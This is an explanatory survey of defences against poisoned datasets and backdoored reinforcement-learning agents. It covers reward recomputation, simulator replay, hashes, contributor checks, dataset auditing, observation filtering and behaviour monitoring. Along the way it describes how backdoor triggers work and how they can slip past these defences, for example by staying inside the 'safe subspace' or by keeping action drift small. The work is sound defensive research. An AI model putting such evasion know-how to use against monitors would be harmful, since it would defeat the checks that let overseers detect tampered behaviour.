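A defender can compare the records in a suspect dataset with something the attacker cannot edit, such as the reward formula, a simulator or the original publisher's copy of the file, instead of relying on the dataset's own statistics. Other checks examine the trained agent rather than the data.

### Recomputing rewards

Many simulated tasks use a published formula for the reward. If the dataset contains the quantities in the formula, a defender can recompute every reward and flag the records that disagree. In the standard version of Half-Cheetah, the formula is:

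reward = distance moved forward / 0.05 − 0.1 × sum of the squared action values

A step lasts 0.05 seconds, so the first term is the forward speed in metres per second. The action has six values between −1 and 1, which control the joints, so the second term is at most 0.6.

Suppose the robot moves 0.06 metres in one step and all six action values are 0.5. Its speed is 1.2, the control cost is 0.1 × 6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and the reward should be 1.05. If the record shows 5.2, the reward doesn't match the movement, because the robot would have had to move about 0.27 metres, more than four times as far as it did. A low-reward scan would miss this, since 5.2 is a high reward but not an implausible one. The best Half-Cheetah agent that Gong and colleagues trained on clean data earned about 4.7 per step. The same scan might flag the record if it showed the correct reward of 1.05.

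A Half-Cheetah observation includes the forward speed but not the horizontal position. Without a separate record of position, the defender has to estimate the distance from the speeds before and after the step and allow for some error. Suppose honest rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the defender accepts differences of up to 0.5. About 21% of BAFFLE's tampered records would pass, because their true rewards were already close to the 75th percentile. If 1% of honest records fail the check, recall is 79% and precision is about 90% at a poisoning rate of 10%. These figures are calculated from the attack's design, not measured in an experiment, and they ignore the small effect of the changed actions on the control cost.

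Recomputing rewards is even more useful against an attack that changes only rewards, because the defender can restore the correct rewards instead of deleting the records. It is less useful against an attack that changes only actions. In Half-Cheetah, changing a record's action alters the expected reward by at most 0.6, and changing an action value from 0.5 to −0.5 does not alter it.

Some rewards, such as people's ratings of an answer, have no formula. Others depend on information missing from the dataset. For example, the driving task that Gong and colleagues used penalises collisions, which a defender may be unable to recognise in a 48-by-48-pixel image.

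### Replaying actions

A defender with a simulator can also check the next state. They set the simulator to the recorded state, apply the recorded action for one step, and compare the result with the recorded next state and reward. In the warehouse file, this would expose a record in which going round leads to the ramp, even if no other record contradicted it.

BAFFLE's robot records should fail this replay test, and so should records in which an attacker has replaced only the action. In Half-Cheetah, the same state and action always give the same next state, and the missing horizontal position does not matter because the ground is the same everywhere. Untampered records should therefore match the replay closely if the defender uses the same version of the simulator. At 5,000 steps per second, replaying 1,000,000 records would take just over three minutes.

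Real robots are harder to check because of sensor noise and simulator errors. Suppose a false action would change a joint's next speed by 0.3 radians per second. If replays of untampered records are accurate to 0.001, the false record is obvious. If noise and simulator errors have a combined standard deviation of 0.2, flagging every difference above 0.4 would catch 31% of the false records but also flag 4.6% of the untampered ones. If 10% of the records were poisoned, only 43% of the flagged records would be false.

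There may be no simulator good enough to check logs of human driving or medical treatment, because the next state depends on things the logs don't include, such as what another driver was about to do. A defender could instead train a model to predict the next state, but that requires trusted data.

Random environments cause a different problem. If a robot slips in 10% of its attempts to climb the ramp, a single recorded slip could be real or false. With 1,000 attempts, a defender would expect about 100 slips and should be suspicious of 300, but could not tell which of the 300 were false. The same applies to the two environments with identical datasets, where an action never succeeds in one and succeeds 4% of the time in the other. A defender who knows that the true rate is 4% would expect about 100 successes in 2,500 attempts. Finding none would show that the data is wrong, but the false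 failures would look the same as the real ones.

Replay also cannot reveal interference during collection, because the simulator will agree with an accurate log of a bad action.

### Hashes

Gong and colleagues recommend that dataset owners publish a hash of the file, so that users can check whether their download matches the original.

Checking a dataset's hash protects against someone who alters the dataset and republishes it, provided that users get the original hash from the owner. An attacker who controls a download page can replace both the file and the hash beside it. A hash of the whole file does not show which records have changed, but the owner could publish a separate hash for each trajectory. With the common SHA-256 method, the hashes for 1,000 trajectories would take about 32 kilobytes.

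A matching hash doesn't show whether the original data was poisoned. A malicious provider could publish a correct hash of a poisoned file, and so could an honest owner who accepted a poisoned contribution before calculating the hash.

### Contributors and deletion requests

Recording who supplied each trajectory makes some tampering easier to find. Suppose ten people each contribute 100,000 records, and one gives every record a reward at the 75th percentile, as in BAFFLE. The dataset's average reward barely changes. But if honest rewards follow a bell curve, that contributor's average is 0.67 standard deviations above the others', and their rewards do not vary.

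Records from honest contributors can also differ, for instance because the contributors use different robots or have different skills. It is therefore most useful to compare contributors' records of the same action in similar states. An attacker can weaken this comparison by spreading the tampered records over many accounts.

Contributor records could also improve the voting method of Wu and colleagues, which trains separate policies on separate groups of trajectories. If each contributor's data goes into a single group, someone with one account can influence only one vote, however many trajectories they upload.

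Deletion requests also need care, because in the attack by Wang and colleagues, deleting a harmless batch of records activates a backdoor. Deleting everything from the same contributor would remove the harmful records too.

An auditor who compares the agents before and after a deletion, as Wang and colleagues suggest, may not need to know the trigger. Because the harmful records still in the dataset contain the trigger, the auditor could give every remaining state to both agents and look for states where their actions differ most. Nobody appears to have tested this.

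### Auditing which dataset an agent used

Du, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ORL-AUDITOR*, describe a way for dataset owners to show that someone trained an agent on their data without permission. For each trajectory in the owner's dataset, the method works as follows:

1. Train 15 "shadow" agents on the dataset with different random settings, and a separate network that estimates action values.
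2. Give the trajectory's states to the shadow agents and the suspect agent, and record the actions they choose.
3. Estimate the values of those actions, and measure how far each agent's sequence of values is from the shadow agents' average.
4. Use a statistical test for outliers to decide whether the suspect agent's distance is too large for an agent trained on this dataset.

Du and colleagues report an accuracy above 95% and a false positive rate below 2.88%. On four public Half-Cheetah datasets, the method correctly recognised 97–98% of trajectories when the agent had been trained on the dataset, and had no false positives. Results were less reliable elsewhere. For one algorithm on a two-legged walking task, about 12% of the decisions for agents trained on other data were false positives, well above the reported 2.88%.

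The audit is not designed to find tampering. The shadow agents and the value network all learn from the dataset, so any false records become part of the standard for comparison. Once someone has found a poisoned dataset, the audit could still help identify published agents that may have been trained on it. Distinguishing a poisoned dataset from its clean original would be harder than distinguishing datasets from different policies, which is what Du and colleagues tested, because agents trained on the poisoned and clean versions should behave almost identically when the trigger is absent.

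### Filtering the agent's observations

If the dataset is no longer available, or the checks on it are inconclusive, a defender can try to protect the trained agent. More training on clean data may not be enough. Gong and colleagues retrained their poisoned agents for a tenth of the original training time on the clean records that the attack had replaced. Performance with the trigger present changed by 3.4%, 8.1%, −0.9% and 1.2% in the four tasks.

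*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that instead removes unusual parts of each observation before the agent receives it. The researchers run the agent in an environment known to be free of triggers and find the directions in which its observations vary, which form a "safe subspace". During use, the defence keeps only the part of each observation that lies in this subspace.

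In their test on the video game Boxing, the observation has 32 numbers, one of which is always 0 in normal play. The trigger sets that number to 255, and the defence resets it to 0. The defence needed at most 24 clean observations to restore the agent's normal performance in Boxing, but tens of thousands in Breakout.

Bharti and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the protected agent's return can fall below the best possible return:

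loss ≤ L / (1 − γ)² × √(discarded variance) + ε

L measures how sharply the agent's choice of action can change with the observation. The discarded variance is how much normal observations vary outside the safe subspace, and ε shrinks as the defender collects more clean observations. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no return can exceed 100. If L = 1, a discarded variance of 0.0001 makes the first term 100, so the guarantee is useful only when normal observations vary very little outside the safe subspace.

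The proof also assumes that the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace. BAFFLE's robot triggers fit this assumption poorly because they use ordinary values of speeds that constantly vary. Gong and colleagues tested the defence on agents that received the trigger once every 20 steps. The table averages the agents' returns over eight algorithms.

| Task | No trigger | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, with defence | Share of the loss recovered |
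|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,701 | 1,649 | 1,813 | 16% |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,759 | 2,851 | 3,041 | 21% |
| Walker2d | 2,075 | 1,497 | 1,567 | 12% |
| Driving | 183 | 142 | 167 | 60% |

The defence worked best on the driving task, where the trigger is a white square that probably differs more from normal observations.

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, designed a trigger to exploit the same weakness, a missing tile in Breakout that looks normal but cannot occur under the game's rules. The defence did not improve the agent's performance and took several days to run, longer than training the agent. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which protects agents that manage mobile networks, needs as few as eight clean observations but still assumes that the trigger lies outside the safe subspace.

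### Watching the agent's behaviour

Vyas and colleagues suggest monitoring the agent's internal activations during use. They trained simple classifiers on activations from 10,000 clean episodes of a navigation game. The classifiers detected up to 92% of episodes with a trigger and raised false alarms in 3% of clean episodes. If one episode in 1,000 contained a trigger, only about 3% of the alarms would be real.

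Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, monitor the agent's action probabilities instead. From clean runs, they calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the probability p of each action. The drift score for a step is:

½ × sum over all actions of ((p − μ) / σ)²

Suppose an agent normally chooses three actions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the probabilities change to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the drift score is ½ × (9 + 4 + 1) = 7. A step counts as abnormal if its score is higher than 95% of the scores in clean runs. After five abnormal steps in a row, the system starts to replace the agent's action 50% of the time with the most common action at the same point in clean runs.

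The table shows average scores in four Atari games.

| Game | No trigger, no defence | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, safe subspace | Trigger, BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 221 | 518 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 429 | 783 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | 825 | 1,656 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | not tested | 18.2 |

BehaviorGuard restored normal scores in all four games. The safe subspace did much worse, and it reduced the Breakout score from 445 to 212 when no trigger was present. These results conflict with those of Bharti and colleagues. A shortage of clean data may be one reason. In their timing test, Yu and colleagues prepared the safe subspace with ten episodes of at most 2,000 steps, while Bharti and colleagues used 32,768 observations for some of their Breakout tests.

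BehaviorGuard's success in these games may not carry over to BAFFLE. Its main single-agent tests used attacks on online training and games with a short list of actions, whereas the actions of BAFFLE's robots are continuous forces. Yu and colleagues leave continuous actions, and attackers who deliberately keep the drift small, to future work. BehaviorGuard can act only once five steps in a row are abnormal, and a trigger that appears for one step at a time may never cause that. If a trigger lasts 20 steps and every step is abnormal, BehaviorGuard can act from the fifth step onwards and would replace about eight of the 20 actions. The replacement action depends only on the time since the start of the run, which could be dangerous for a car in changing traffic.

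A defender can also search for the trigger before deployment. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) uses planning to look for inputs that activate a backdoor. In a task with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, it accepts a candidate trigger if the agent's return is far lower with that trigger than with 500 random action sequences. This search requires an environment where the agent can fail safely.

### Choosing checks in practice

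The table ranks the checks by how easily someone who has downloaded a dataset could use them.

| Rank | Check | What the user needs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare hashes | A hash from the original owner | Cannot detect data that was bad at source |
| 2 | Recompute rewards | The formula and all its inputs | Misses most changes to actions |
| 3 | Replay actions | An accurate simulator | Misses harmful actions that really happened |
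| 4 | Compare contributors | A record of who supplied each trajectory | Attackers can use several accounts |
| 5 | Monitor or filter the trained agent | Clean runs in the real or simulated environment | Acts only after training, with little evidence for offline data |
| 6 | Audit which dataset an agent used | Many extra agents trained on the dataset | Does not test whether the data is honest |

For a public robot benchmark, a user can often do the first three checks in an afternoon. Logs of human driving may have no reward formula or accurate simulator, so only the hash and the contributor records may be left to check. A small set of trusted trajectories and close monitoring of the trained agent then become more important.
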